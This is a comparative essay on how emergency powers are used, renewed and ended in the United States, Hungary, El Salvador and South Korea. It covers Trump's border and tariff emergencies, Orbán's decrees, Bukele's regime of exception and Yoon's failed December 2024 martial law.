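Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19, in April 2023. The House passed that resolution by 229 votes to 197 and the Senate by 68 to 23. The House majority was too small to override a veto, so the resolution succeeded only because President Joe Biden signed it.

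### Fifty-one emergencies

The Brennan Center counted 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The White House extended it for another year in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), on the grounds that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that settled the original crisis.

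These numbers make American government look more dependent on emergency powers than it is. Most of the emergencies exist to support sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It allows the president to block dealings with foreign countries and people once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. If he let the emergency over Belarus or South Sudan lapse, he would lose the legal basis for freezing the assets of officials sanctioned under it. Presidents renew these declarations every year because the policy continues, whether or not the threat is still sudden.

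But the total has grown from 34 in October 2019. A New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to the start of Donald Trump's second term. The Brennan Center for Justice lists eleven between 20 January 2025 and June 2026. The subjects have widened beyond sanctions to domestic energy supply and import taxes, and in 2026 the government also issued emergency orders against AI models.

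### The border wall

In February 2019 Congress passed a budget that included money for border security but none for the wall Trump wanted on the Mexican border. He signed it and on 15 February declared a national emergency, which he used to redirect billions of dollars from military construction to the wall.

The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and on 14 March the Senate, which Trump's party controlled, agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. That September Congress passed a second resolution, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House, but Trump vetoed it and the Senate failed to override him.

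Dayton notes that under the original act, the Senate's vote in March would have ended the emergency after 27 days. Instead, it lasted more than 23 months, until Biden ended it on his first day in office. Trump declared a new emergency at the border on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

Hindenburg had to dissolve the Reichstag in July 1930 to save his finance decree from a hostile majority. An American president cannot dissolve Congress, but since *Chadha* he has not needed to, because a simple majority in both chambers cannot end a national emergency over his veto.

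Even a successful vote would not have undone actions already taken, because under the act, as amended, ending an emergency only stops further use of the powers. A president who moves quickly can therefore sign contracts that outlast the emergency.

### The tariffs of 2025

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. Congress has delegated parts of that power to the president in several trade statutes, with conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them before 2025.

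On 1 February 2025 Trump declared emergencies, mostly over illegal drugs, and announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 2 April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every trading partner. The United States had run trade deficits for decades, so the April declaration is hard to see as a response to a sudden crisis.

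Importers sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their rulings during the appeal, so the tariffs stayed in force. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

The decision depended on the meaning of the words "regulate ... importation". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Court reasoned that governments regulate many things without taxing them, and the administration could not name any federal statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none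 of them lets the president raise revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to control imports, and that the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce has included tariffs since the country's founding.

Three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. Gorsuch defended the doctrine by warning that if courts read a delegation too broadly, Congress may find it almost impossible to get the power back. The 2019 vote counts support his warning, since a president can veto a bill that would correct the courts' reading.

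The Court decided what the president may do in an emergency but not whether one existed, so all the declarations survived. On 24 March 2026, a month after losing the case, Trump renewed the emergency over the trade deficit for another year.

Trump ended the tariffs that rested on IEEPA, but within hours he announced new ones under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which, like IEEPA, no earlier president had used for tariffs. Section 122 allows an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The government's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits, because trade deficits are conceptually distinct from balance-of-payments deficits. Trump also kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty-free treatment of small parcels.

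The new tariffs were more limited than the old ones because Section 122 caps their rate and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The National Emergencies Act, by contrast, lets an emergency continue without Congress's approval. The administration had already kept its emergency tariffs in place for about a year before the Court ruled, and the ruling did not settle whether importers would get their money back.

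### Bills to reverse the default

Congress can still require its own approval under *Chadha*, because it can approve by passing an ordinary statute that the president signs. Soon after the decision, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, proposed fast-track votes on laws to confirm executive actions. Biden, then a senator, argued in 1984 for powers that expire automatically. The modern reform bills combine the two ideas.

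The best-known reform bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019, which Republican Senator Mike Lee sponsored. It would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, and would have required another resolution for each yearly renewal. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, reports that 18 Republican senators co-sponsored the bill while a Republican was president. A Senate committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

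Members reintroduced the idea in every Congress from 2019 to 2024. A 2021 version, S. 241, added that a later law would override the new rules only if it referred to them specifically. The REPUBLIC Act, a 2024 Senate bill, also required a joint resolution for every renewal. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, recommends applying the renewal rule to emergencies already in force.

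The 2019 bill exempted emergencies declared under IEEPA, because its supporters wanted presidents to be able to impose sanctions quickly. To prevent evasion, it covered any emergency that combined IEEPA with other emergency powers. But Aftergood notes that all but three of the 34 emergencies then in force were based on IEEPA. The bill would have covered the border wall emergency but probably not the 2025 tariffs, which relied on IEEPA for their emergency authority.

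There are good reasons for some exemption. If approval came a week late, the owners of frozen assets could move them out of reach, and a later vote would not recover them. Congress would also have to pass dozens of renewals a year, and members could hold up sanctions on one country to win concessions on something unrelated. But a total exemption goes further than these problems require. Congress could put long-standing sanctions into ordinary statutes and keep the approval rule for new measures.

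*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) proposes stricter limits that also cover sanctions. EconoTimes reports that Somin and another legal scholar, Joshua Braver, would let an ordinary national emergency last only 10 to 14 days without new legislation, depending on whether Congress is in session. Somin would let actions under IEEPA last 30 or 60 days and let courts examine whether the threat is unusual and extraordinary. He would also bar sanctions against democratic allies. The shorter limit would leave a president less time for irreversible steps, but it might be hard to meet if an attack prevented Congress from gathering.

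Another objection is that congressional approval would become a formality. The Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations if the 2019 bill passed, though it thought presidents might declare fewer or shorter emergencies. An approval rule does little when the president has a loyal majority, as Duterte had in the Philippines, but it would have mattered in 2019, when majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency but could not override his veto.

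A president can veto a reform bill, just as a president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, so reform needs two-thirds of both chambers unless a president is willing to give up power. *Chadha* accidentally entrenched the president's control over emergencies almost as firmly as a supermajority rule written by Congress would have.

### Overuse and subversion

A president overuses an emergency clause when he applies it to problems that are not sudden, or that Congress could deal with by ordinary law. He subverts the constitution when he uses the clause to disable the people and institutions that could remove or overrule him, as Marcos did. A president who only overuses the clause still has to face voters and courts.

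American presidents have greatly overused national emergencies since 1976, but the record does not show any of them using a declared emergency to stay in power. Trump lost the 2020 election while his border emergency was in force, and his successor ended it on his first day in office. When the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs, the administration withdrew them, though it quickly found a partial substitute.

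Overuse of emergency powers can still damage a constitution. Legislatures restrain executives largely through their control of taxes and spending. The emergency declared for the border wall let a president spend money on something Congress had refused to fund, and those declared for the tariffs let him raise over $130 billion without a vote. A president who can tax and spend without Congress has less reason to bargain with it about anything else.

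The rule for ending emergencies would also protect a president who did attempt subversion. In *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Herman (2026) argues that the Constitution gives presidents no basis for declaring an emergency to take control of elections from the states. If a president tried it anyway, 34 senators could keep his declaration in force. Stopping him would then depend on judges, who can act within days in election cases, and on the state officials who run the vote.

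## Hungary and El Salvador, where a dominant party renewed the emergency

The American reform bills would make an emergency lapse unless Congress votes to keep it. El Salvador's constitution already has a strict rule of this kind, under which a suspension of rights ends after 30 days unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to renew it. Hungary adopted a looser version in November 2022. Yet Hungary's emergency lasted, with one break, from March 2020 to May 2026, and El Salvador's, which began in March 2022, was still in force in December 2026. In both countries, the governing party and its allies had enough seats to approve every renewal without opposition votes.

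### The Hungarian state of danger

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over COVID-19 on 11 March 2020. A state of danger lets the government override acts of parliament by decree. Under the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution, these decrees at the time lapsed after 15 days unless parliament authorised the government to extend them. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government asked parliament to authorise all its emergency decrees, including future ones, until the government decided the emergency was over.

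To pass the bill immediately, the government needed four-fifths of parliament to waive the usual timetable, and the opposition refused. A week later, on 30 March, Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally used their two-thirds majority to pass it under the normal timetable, as Act XII of 2020. The act also suspended by-elections and set prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hampered the response to the epidemic.

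Critics compared the act with Hitler's Enabling Act. The government replied that parliament could withdraw the authorisation at any time. The government ended the state of danger in June 2020, after the first wave of infections, to the surprise of the harshest critics, but it declared another in November. The next two authorisation acts had end dates, but parliament extended the second several times. By early 2022 the government had lifted most restrictions but not the state of danger.

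After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Hungarian government used the pandemic emergency to deal with the consequences. *Government by Decree* (Horváth 2026) counts 44 emergency decrees in the next three months. At least two-thirds of them clearly responded to the war, for example by housing refugees or capping fuel prices, but their legal basis was still the pandemic emergency. In May parliament amended the Fundamental Law so that armed conflict or a humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government declared a second state of danger the same day, moved 37 pandemic decrees into it and ended the first one a week later.

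The new trigger did not require any danger inside Hungary, and the Hungarian government could not end the condition that met it. The amendment also shows that a narrow trigger does little to restrain a party with enough votes to rewrite it.

From November 2022, a state of danger could last 30 days, and parliament could authorise any number of extensions of up to 180 days each. Horváth compared three successive authorisation acts and found their texts almost identical. The explanation attached to each gave only one sentence of reasoning, that the war and its effects on Hungary "have not changed in the recent period". None explained why ordinary law was inadequate, or why the government needed the full 180 days every time. The last extension, in October 2025, kept the emergency in force through the election of April 2026. In *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025),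 András Kristóf Kádár of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, told Telex that the government adjusted the danger of war to its political interests.

### What the decrees were for

Horváth found 1,081 emergency decrees between March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 455 departed from a total of 224 different acts of parliament. The government published its reasons for only ten.

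Horváth could see no real connection between at least a hundred decrees and the pandemic or the war. One decree cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27% to 5%, citing the war. Others let local councils permit the burning of garden waste, stopped the liberalisation of taxi fares in Budapest and allowed a Catholic diocese to fell trees on school building sites.

Some decrees weakened people who opposed government policies. In April 2020 the government took control of a large industrial site away from Göd, a town near Budapest whose council opposed an investment by Samsung there. In February 2022 it restricted teachers' right to strike. In April 2023, when residents of several towns were protesting against planned battery factories, it allowed public hearings to be held without the public present.

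The decree of 3 February 2026 interfered most directly with the courts, ordering them to end lawsuits over a "solidarity contribution" that local governments had to pay to the state. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026), the lawsuits included one brought by the city of Budapest, and the decree also kept the affected councils from suing again.

The hundred unrelated decrees are less than a tenth of the total, and the government relied on emergency decrees less as each crisis eased. Their share of all government decrees fell from more than half during the first wave of the pandemic to under a fifth from April 2024. Horváth's figures show a real crisis power that the government also used whenever it was convenient, and do not support the view that the emergency was mostly a pretext. From November 2022 the law made such use easy by permitting emergency decrees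 on subjects as broad as "living conditions" and the operation of local government.

The Constitutional Court, whose members Orbán's majority had chosen, did little to enforce the link to the crisis. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), the court considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025, rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the rule in question. A government can therefore avoid a ruling by withdrawing a decree after it has had its effect. In the court's defence, Hungary's new government told the Commission that the judges can rule only on the petitions they receive.

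On 6 May 2026, more than three weeks after Orbán lost the election, the court retroactively annulled the main parts of the decree on the councils' lawsuits. The judges may have waited until it was safe to rule against him, but they took only eleven weeks to decide the case, and one ruling is not enough to establish their motives.

### How the Hungarian emergency ended

In January 2026, while Orbán was still in office, a constitutional amendment tightened the rules again by requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament for the government to override an act by decree. According to *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*, in Daily News Hungary, parliament could specify which provisions the government might set aside and for what purpose, for six months at most. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee called this safeguard "largely illusory" because the governing parties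 had two-thirds of the seats.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026, and it too won a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Magyar had criticised Orbán's system of government, but he asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May. If the emergency expired without new legislation, at least 160 emergency decrees would lapse at once, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The outgoing government declined, and the new parliament turned the decrees into statutes at its first sitting, on 9 May. The state of danger expired on 13 May.

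The emergency expired automatically once the party that had always renewed it was leaving office. But after six years, so much ordinary regulation depended on the emergency that even an opponent of that party wanted more time. Orbán's subsidised fuel prices and cap on retailers' profit margins also remained in place after the emergency ended, and are now ordinary law. Orbán's own majority had converted decrees into statutes in the same way in 2025.

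Hungary still has another emergency, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which has applied to the whole country since March 2016. The government can renew it without asking parliament because it rests on an ordinary statute. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to 31 December. In a statement carried by infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026), Magyar cited a sudden border crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, and promised to create a lawful system of border protection in the remaining weeks. Human Rights Watch argues in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify the measure do not exist.

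Magyar's extension lasts less than four months and, unlike Orbán's renewals, comes with a promise of replacement. But like the 2022 amendment, it relies on events in another country. The new parliament has also made it easier to pass laws quickly. The European Commission notes that in June parliament raised the limit on bills passed under its fastest procedure from four to ten each half-year. This procedure skips the general debate in the full chamber.

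### El Salvador's regime of exception

Gangs killed more than 80 people in El Salvador within three days in late March 2022. On 27 March, the Legislative Assembly approved a *régimen de excepción* (regime of exception) at President Nayib Bukele's request.

Articles 29 and 30 of the constitution govern such a regime. The Assembly can suspend certain rights in cases such as war, epidemic or serious disturbances of public order. Two-thirds of all deputies must vote for the suspension, or three-quarters if it covers the rights of people under arrest. The suspension lasts up to 30 days, and the Assembly can renew it for the same period if the circumstances that led to it continue.

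The March decree suspended rights of people under arrest. Police could hold someone for 15 days, instead of 72 hours, before bringing the case to a judge. During that time, they did not have to tell detainees the reason for their arrest or let them see a lawyer. They could also intercept private communications without a court order. The decree suspended freedom of association too, but the Assembly later restored it.

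*Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Diario Co Latino, 25 November 2026) reported the 57th extension of El Salvador's state of emergency, until 27 December. By September, police had arrested more than 93,000 people, according to *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (La Prensa, 2026). That is roughly one person in 65 in a country of about six million.

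Many of those arrested had nothing to do with gangs. Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. By mid-2024, the Salvadoran human rights group Cristosal had counted 261 deaths in custody since the emergency began. In May 2025 police arrested Ruth López, who led Cristosal's anti-corruption work, and two months later the group moved its staff out of the country.

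### The seats needed to refuse

Two years earlier, Bukele had failed to prolong an emergency under the same constitution. Opposition parties held a majority in the Assembly in 2020, and they let a law restricting rights during the pandemic expire. When Bukele tried in May to extend the wider state of emergency by his own decree, the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court suspended the decree within days.

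Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won the February 2021 legislative election. On 1 May, at its first session, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, and installed replacements the same night. The constitution allows two-thirds of the deputies to remove a judge, but only for causes set out in law, and the Assembly held no hearing to establish one. When the regime of exception began eleven months later, neither the Assembly nor the Constitutional Chamber, which had stopped Bukele in 2020, was independent of him.

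If a decision needs q votes in a legislature with N seats, its opponents can block it only if they hold at least N − q + 1 seats. The table applies this to the four legislatures that granted the emergencies. For Hungary it uses the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and for El Salvador the three-quarters majority needed to suspend the rights of people under arrest.

| Legislature | Seats | Governing party and allies | Votes required | Seats needed to block | Seats held by others |
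|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, elected 2018 | 199 | 133 | 133 | 67 | 66 |
| Hungary, elected 2022 | 199 | 135 | 133 | 67 | 64 |
| El Salvador, elected 2021 | 84 | 64 | 63 | 22 | 20 |
| El Salvador, elected 2024 | 60 | 57 | 45 | 16 | 3 |

In three of the four legislatures, the opposition nearly had enough seats to block emergency measures. In Hungary in 2020, it was one seat short. In El Salvador in 2022, Nuevas Ideas held 56 of the 63 seats it needed, so its three small allies, with eight seats between them, could have stopped the suspension of detainees' rights but chose not to.

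By 2024 the opposition in El Salvador was far short of the seats needed to block an extension. In June 2023, during the emergency, the Assembly cut its seats from 84 to 60 and adopted a counting method that favours large parties. The next year Nuevas Ideas won about 71% of the vote and 54 of the 60 seats. News Millenium reported in *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) that the governing bloc cast 57 votes for the 55th extension, which would be enough to meet even a nine-tenths requirement.

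Electoral rules had a similar effect in Hungary, where Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2018 with just under half of the vote, under an electoral law it had written. A supermajority rule is meant to ensure that a decision has support beyond one party, but it cannot do this if one party can win a supermajority of seats alone. Such a party can often change the electoral law as well.

Short terms have the same weakness. A 30-day limit has given Salvadoran deputies 57 chances to end the emergency, but members of the same bloc decide each time. Frequent votes still let governing deputies change their minds and leave a record of who supported each renewal, though both pose little risk to a government whose deputies are disciplined.

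### The governments' reasons

Orbán's government argued that it needed to respond quickly to refugees, energy prices and economic disruption. This was a good argument in the spring of 2022 but a much weaker one by 2025, because parliament had had three years to put lasting rules into statutes, and the governing parties could have passed any they wanted. Poland, Slovakia and Romania also border Ukraine, and none of them kept a constitutional emergency going for four years because of the war.

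Bukele's government has a stronger case, because the killings that led to its emergency have largely stopped. The official homicide rate was 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to News Millenium, and 1.9 in 2024.

That comparison overstates what the emergency achieved, since the rate had already fallen to about 18 in 2021. A fairer test compares Bukele's time in office before and after March 2022. The government counted 1,326 days without a homicide between June 2019 and late September 2026, of which 1,212 came after the emergency began. On those figures, about 11% of days before the emergency had no homicide, compared with about 74% of days since.

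The official count leaves out some killings, including those of suspects who died in clashes with police, but these omissions are unlikely to explain so large a change. In December 2021 the US Treasury accused two of Bukele's officials of secretly negotiating with gang leaders to keep killings down. The Salvadoran newspaper El Faro later published recordings suggesting that the massacre that set off the crisis in March 2022 followed the collapse of that deal. The government has denied making a deal.

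The policy is popular with Salvadorans, who re-elected Bukele in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote. Many people can now walk through neighbourhoods that gangs used to control. But popularity does not show that each renewal is necessary. The constitution allows a renewal only while the original circumstances persist. The decree for the 56th extension gave a different purpose, which News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) describes as preserving the security gains already made.

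Hungary's government renewed its emergency because, it said, the situation had not changed, while El Salvador's renews its own by saying that the situation has greatly improved but might get worse again. If a government can use both a continuing problem and success against it to justify renewal, no change in conditions would require it to end the emergency. Bukele's supporters can argue that gangs really could return if the police lost these powers, but since January 2025 the governing bloc has been able to amend the constitution with a single vote, so it could write longer detention periods into permanent law and defend them as permanent measures.

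### Whether the emergency caused the capture

In both countries the governing party took control of the main checks on its power before the long emergency began. Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010, replaced the constitution within two years and gradually filled the Constitutional Court with judges it chose. Bukele's party replaced the constitutional judges in 2021, and that September the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it.

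So the emergencies cannot have caused the first and most important steps. But the capture of the courts and legislatures helps explain why the emergencies lasted, because nobody who could end them wanted to.

Emergency powers may still have made the capture worse. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares five countries, including Hungary, and finds that emergencies accelerated democratic decline. It argues that Orbán's government rewrote the emergency rules early on to weaken other institutions. Mészáros (2024) likewise argues in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* that the government used emergencies to expand its political power.

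Their argument is convincing for particular targets, such as opposition-run towns and striking teachers. It is harder to say how much the emergency added overall, because a party with two-thirds of parliament could have passed most of the same measures as statutes. Using decrees let the party act without debating the measures first or giving reasons. It still lost an election held during the emergency, and Orbán left office.

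In El Salvador the emergency let the police detain more people, and for longer, than ordinary law allowed. It also made Bukele more popular, which helped his party win the seats it then used to amend the constitution. In January 2025 the Assembly removed the requirement that a second, newly elected Assembly confirm each amendment. That July it voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six, abolish the run-off and move the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027.

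None of these changes legally depended on the regime of exception. Marcos needed martial law to keep Congress closed while he replaced the Philippine constitution, whereas Bukele's allies had the votes to amend El Salvador's in open session. The emergency probably helped indirectly, by making Bukele more popular and by putting critics at risk of arrest with few protections.

In Turkey, more of the damage came from the emergency itself. The Israel Democracy Institute describes the emergency that followed the failed 2016 coup as pivotal. The government used it to purge the courts and civil service, and amended the constitution to create a presidential system while political activity was restricted. Stricter limits on emergency powers might have protected Turkish institutions that were still partly independent. In El Salvador, such limits would have come too late unless the constitution had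 also protected the judges who had to enforce them.

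## South Korea in December 2024, where a vote ended martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted to end it about two and a half hours later. Unlike Orbán and Bukele, Yoon did not control the legislature. His opponents held 192 of its 300 seats, and the constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of all members demanded it. He sent soldiers and police to stop the vote, but enough members reached the chamber to pass it. Yoon lost office four months later and is now serving a prison sentence.

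### Article 77

Article 77 of the 1987 constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency, if military needs or public order require the use of troops. Yoon declared extraordinary martial law, the stronger of the two forms, which under the Martial Law Act also requires disorder so severe that the administration and the courts can hardly function. The cabinet must deliberate first, the prime minister and the responsible ministers must countersign, and the president must notify the Assembly without delay.

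Extraordinary martial law allows "special measures" on warrants, speech, the press, assembly and association, and on the powers of the executive and the courts. The list omits the legislature, so the president cannot lawfully suspend it. The Martial Law Act also protects legislators from arrest unless they are caught committing a crime.

These protections matter because the last paragraph of Article 77 requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members requests it. That takes 151 votes in a chamber of 300. Martial law has no expiry date, so it continues by default, and a member's absence has the same effect as a vote to keep it. A president can therefore defeat the rule by keeping 150 members out of the chamber. The article also sets no deadline for him to comply and does not stop him from declaring martial law again, much as Hindenburg reissued his finance decree in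 1930.

### The night of 3 to 4 December

Yoon had been discussing martial law with a few officials since at least March 2024, when his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, objected. In September Yoon gave the post to Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. At Kim's confirmation hearing, members of the Assembly asked whether he would recommend martial law. Kim called the idea out of date and said he doubted the army would obey.

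| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree takes effect that bans the activities of the Assembly, local councils and parties and puts the media under military control |
| about 11:05 p.m. | Police, who had closed the Assembly's gates, start letting members in |
| 11:37 p.m. | Police close the gates completely |
| about 11:50 p.m. | The first helicopters land special forces in the grounds |
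| about 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the session |
| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to demand the end of martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet approves the end of martial law |

Article 77 does not permit the decree's ban on the Assembly, and the ban would have removed the only body that could end martial law against the president's will.

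*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the verdict that acting Chief Justice Moon Hyung-bae read out, contains the Constitutional Court's findings about the orders given that night. Yoon told the army's special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-geun, that the members did not yet seem to have a quorum, and that his men should break down the doors and drag everyone out. He called the national police chief, who ordered the complete blockade, six times. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and the party leaders. Other troops went to the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the staff's phones and filmed its computer systems.

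Some members, including Woo and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, climbed over the wall to get in. Lee broadcast his climb live. Other members never got inside. Staff in the building piled furniture against the doors. The 190 members who voted included 18 from Yoon's People Power Party.

Soldiers began to leave soon after the vote, but Yoon took almost three and a half hours to lift martial law. Prosecutors allege that during the night he told one commander to carry on, because he could declare martial law a second or third time.

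### Why martial law failed

Ending martial law took only 151 votes, a majority of all members, and this low threshold helped a great deal. Impeaching a president takes two-thirds, or 200 votes. The first motion to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote and only 195 members took part. A second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85. If Article 77 had also required two-thirds to end martial law, the 190 members in the chamber would have been ten short, with soldiers already in the building. The rule was also easy to apply because it depended only on the number of votes, so nobody had to decide that night whether the emergency was real.

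The 172 opposition members who voted could have ended martial law without any votes from Yoon's party. But the threshold would have been useless if his party had held a loyal majority, as Duterte's allies did in the Philippines.

Assembly members also had to reach the chamber. If 40 of the 190 had stayed outside, the vote would have failed. Police let members through for about half an hour before closing the gates, and many members were in Seoul because it was a weekday during the Assembly's regular session. In 1972, by contrast, the Philippine Congress was about to adjourn when Marcos declared martial law.

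Members also gained time because soldiers and officials were slow to act. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". Kwak did not carry out the order to drag members out. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief of the command that controls airspace over central Seoul, refused the helicopters permission three times because nobody would explain their mission, which delayed them by about forty minutes. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the intelligence service, declined to help find the people on the arrest list.

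Some did comply, including the police chief, who closed the gates, and the soldiers who broke into the building. Yoon had also tried to prevent refusals by replacing Shin and appointing men who had attended his high school to several key posts. Much of the resistance came from lower-ranking officers he had not personally chosen. Such refusal is a check on emergency powers, but a president can weaken it through appointments, and it would disappear if machines carried out the orders.

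It is hard to say how much the law influenced these officers. Posner and Vermeule would expect troops to hesitate to obey an unpopular president regardless of the constitution, and most of the hesitation did come before the vote. But the soldiers left after the vote, hours before Yoon agreed to lift martial law, which suggests that the result gave them a reason to stop. Yoon also seems to have expected the vote to matter, since he sent troops to prevent it.

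Thousands of people gathered outside the Assembly, and some helped members over the wall. Television stations and internet services kept working despite the decree, so the soldiers knew the whole country could see them. On the second anniversary, Lee, Yoon's successor as president, credited the protesters with helping to end martial law.

Poor planning made this easier. Marcos had his opponents arrested and the press closed before telling the public anything, while Yoon announced martial law before his troops were in position. Few officers knew of the plan in advance, which reduced the risk of a leak but left their units unprepared. Commanders had been on alert for a North Korean provocation, but their troops found unarmed civilians and members of parliament.

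### The same rule in 1980

In 1980, South Korea's constitution already contained almost the same termination rule, but the rule did not protect the Assembly. The government had declared martial law in most of the country in October 1979, after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. In December, General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army by force. On 17 May 1980 the cabinet, meeting in a building full of armed soldiers, extended martial law to the whole country.

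That night troops arrested leading politicians and occupied the Assembly. Members had planned a session for 20 May to discuss lifting martial law, but soldiers turned them away at the gates. Between 18 and 27 May the army crushed an uprising in Gwangju and killed well over a hundred people. Military censors kept most of the news from the rest of the country. Chun became president that summer.

These events support Heller's view that the same text works only where officials accept common rules. In 1980 the generals trying to take power commanded the troops themselves and had removed their rivals in the army five months earlier. Yoon had to rely on officers who had spent their careers in a democracy and knew that courts had convicted Chun of insurrection in the 1990s. Won (2025) argues in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that a vote like the one in December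 2024 would have been impossible in the authoritarian period.

### How much depended on chance

Luck played a large part in the timing. Without the colonel's refusals, the helicopters might have landed at about 11:10 p.m., when members were just starting to get through the gates. If the police had also kept the gates shut from the start, fewer than 151 members might well have got inside.

North Korea's restraint was also fortunate. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The flights were meant to provoke an attack that could serve as a pretext. If North Korea had responded with force, the military danger would have been real, and officers and members of Yoon's party would have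 found it harder to oppose him.

But a blocked vote would not necessarily have kept Yoon in power. He would still have faced a hostile majority in the National Assembly, large crowds and an army whose officers were reluctant to use force. Chance probably had more effect on how quickly martial law ended and on whether anyone died than on whether Yoon could have ruled by decree for years. A better-prepared president with a more loyal army could have done much more damage under the same clause.

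### The Constitutional Court's decision

The impeachment on 14 December suspended Yoon from office and sent the case to the Constitutional Court, where six of the nine justices must vote to remove a president. Three seats were vacant when the case arrived, so at first a single justice could have blocked his removal. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached Han too. Han's replacement appointed two justices, and on 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon.

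Yoon's lawyers argued that martial law was a political question and that it had ended too quickly to do any harm. The court rejected both arguments. It then examined whether the conditions for martial law had existed, and was much stricter than the Philippine Supreme Court had been with Duterte. Yoon said the opposition had created a crisis through 22 impeachment motions against officials, cuts to his budget and laws he opposed. The court found that only two of the impeachment cases were still pending, that the Assembly had not yet passed the budget, and that the disputed laws had not taken effect. Yoon also cited suspicions of election fraud, but the court held that suspicions alone did not amount to a grave crisis.

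Yoon also claimed that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court recognised no such form of martial law. The court required an actual crisis that the police could not handle, and a president's own sense of crisis was not enough. The justices agreed that the opposition had failed to compromise, but pointed out that Yoon could have vetoed bills or defended his officials in court.

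The procedure was also unlawful. Yoon briefly told some ministers what he was about to do but did not let them give their opinions. He did not obtain their signatures or notify the Assembly.

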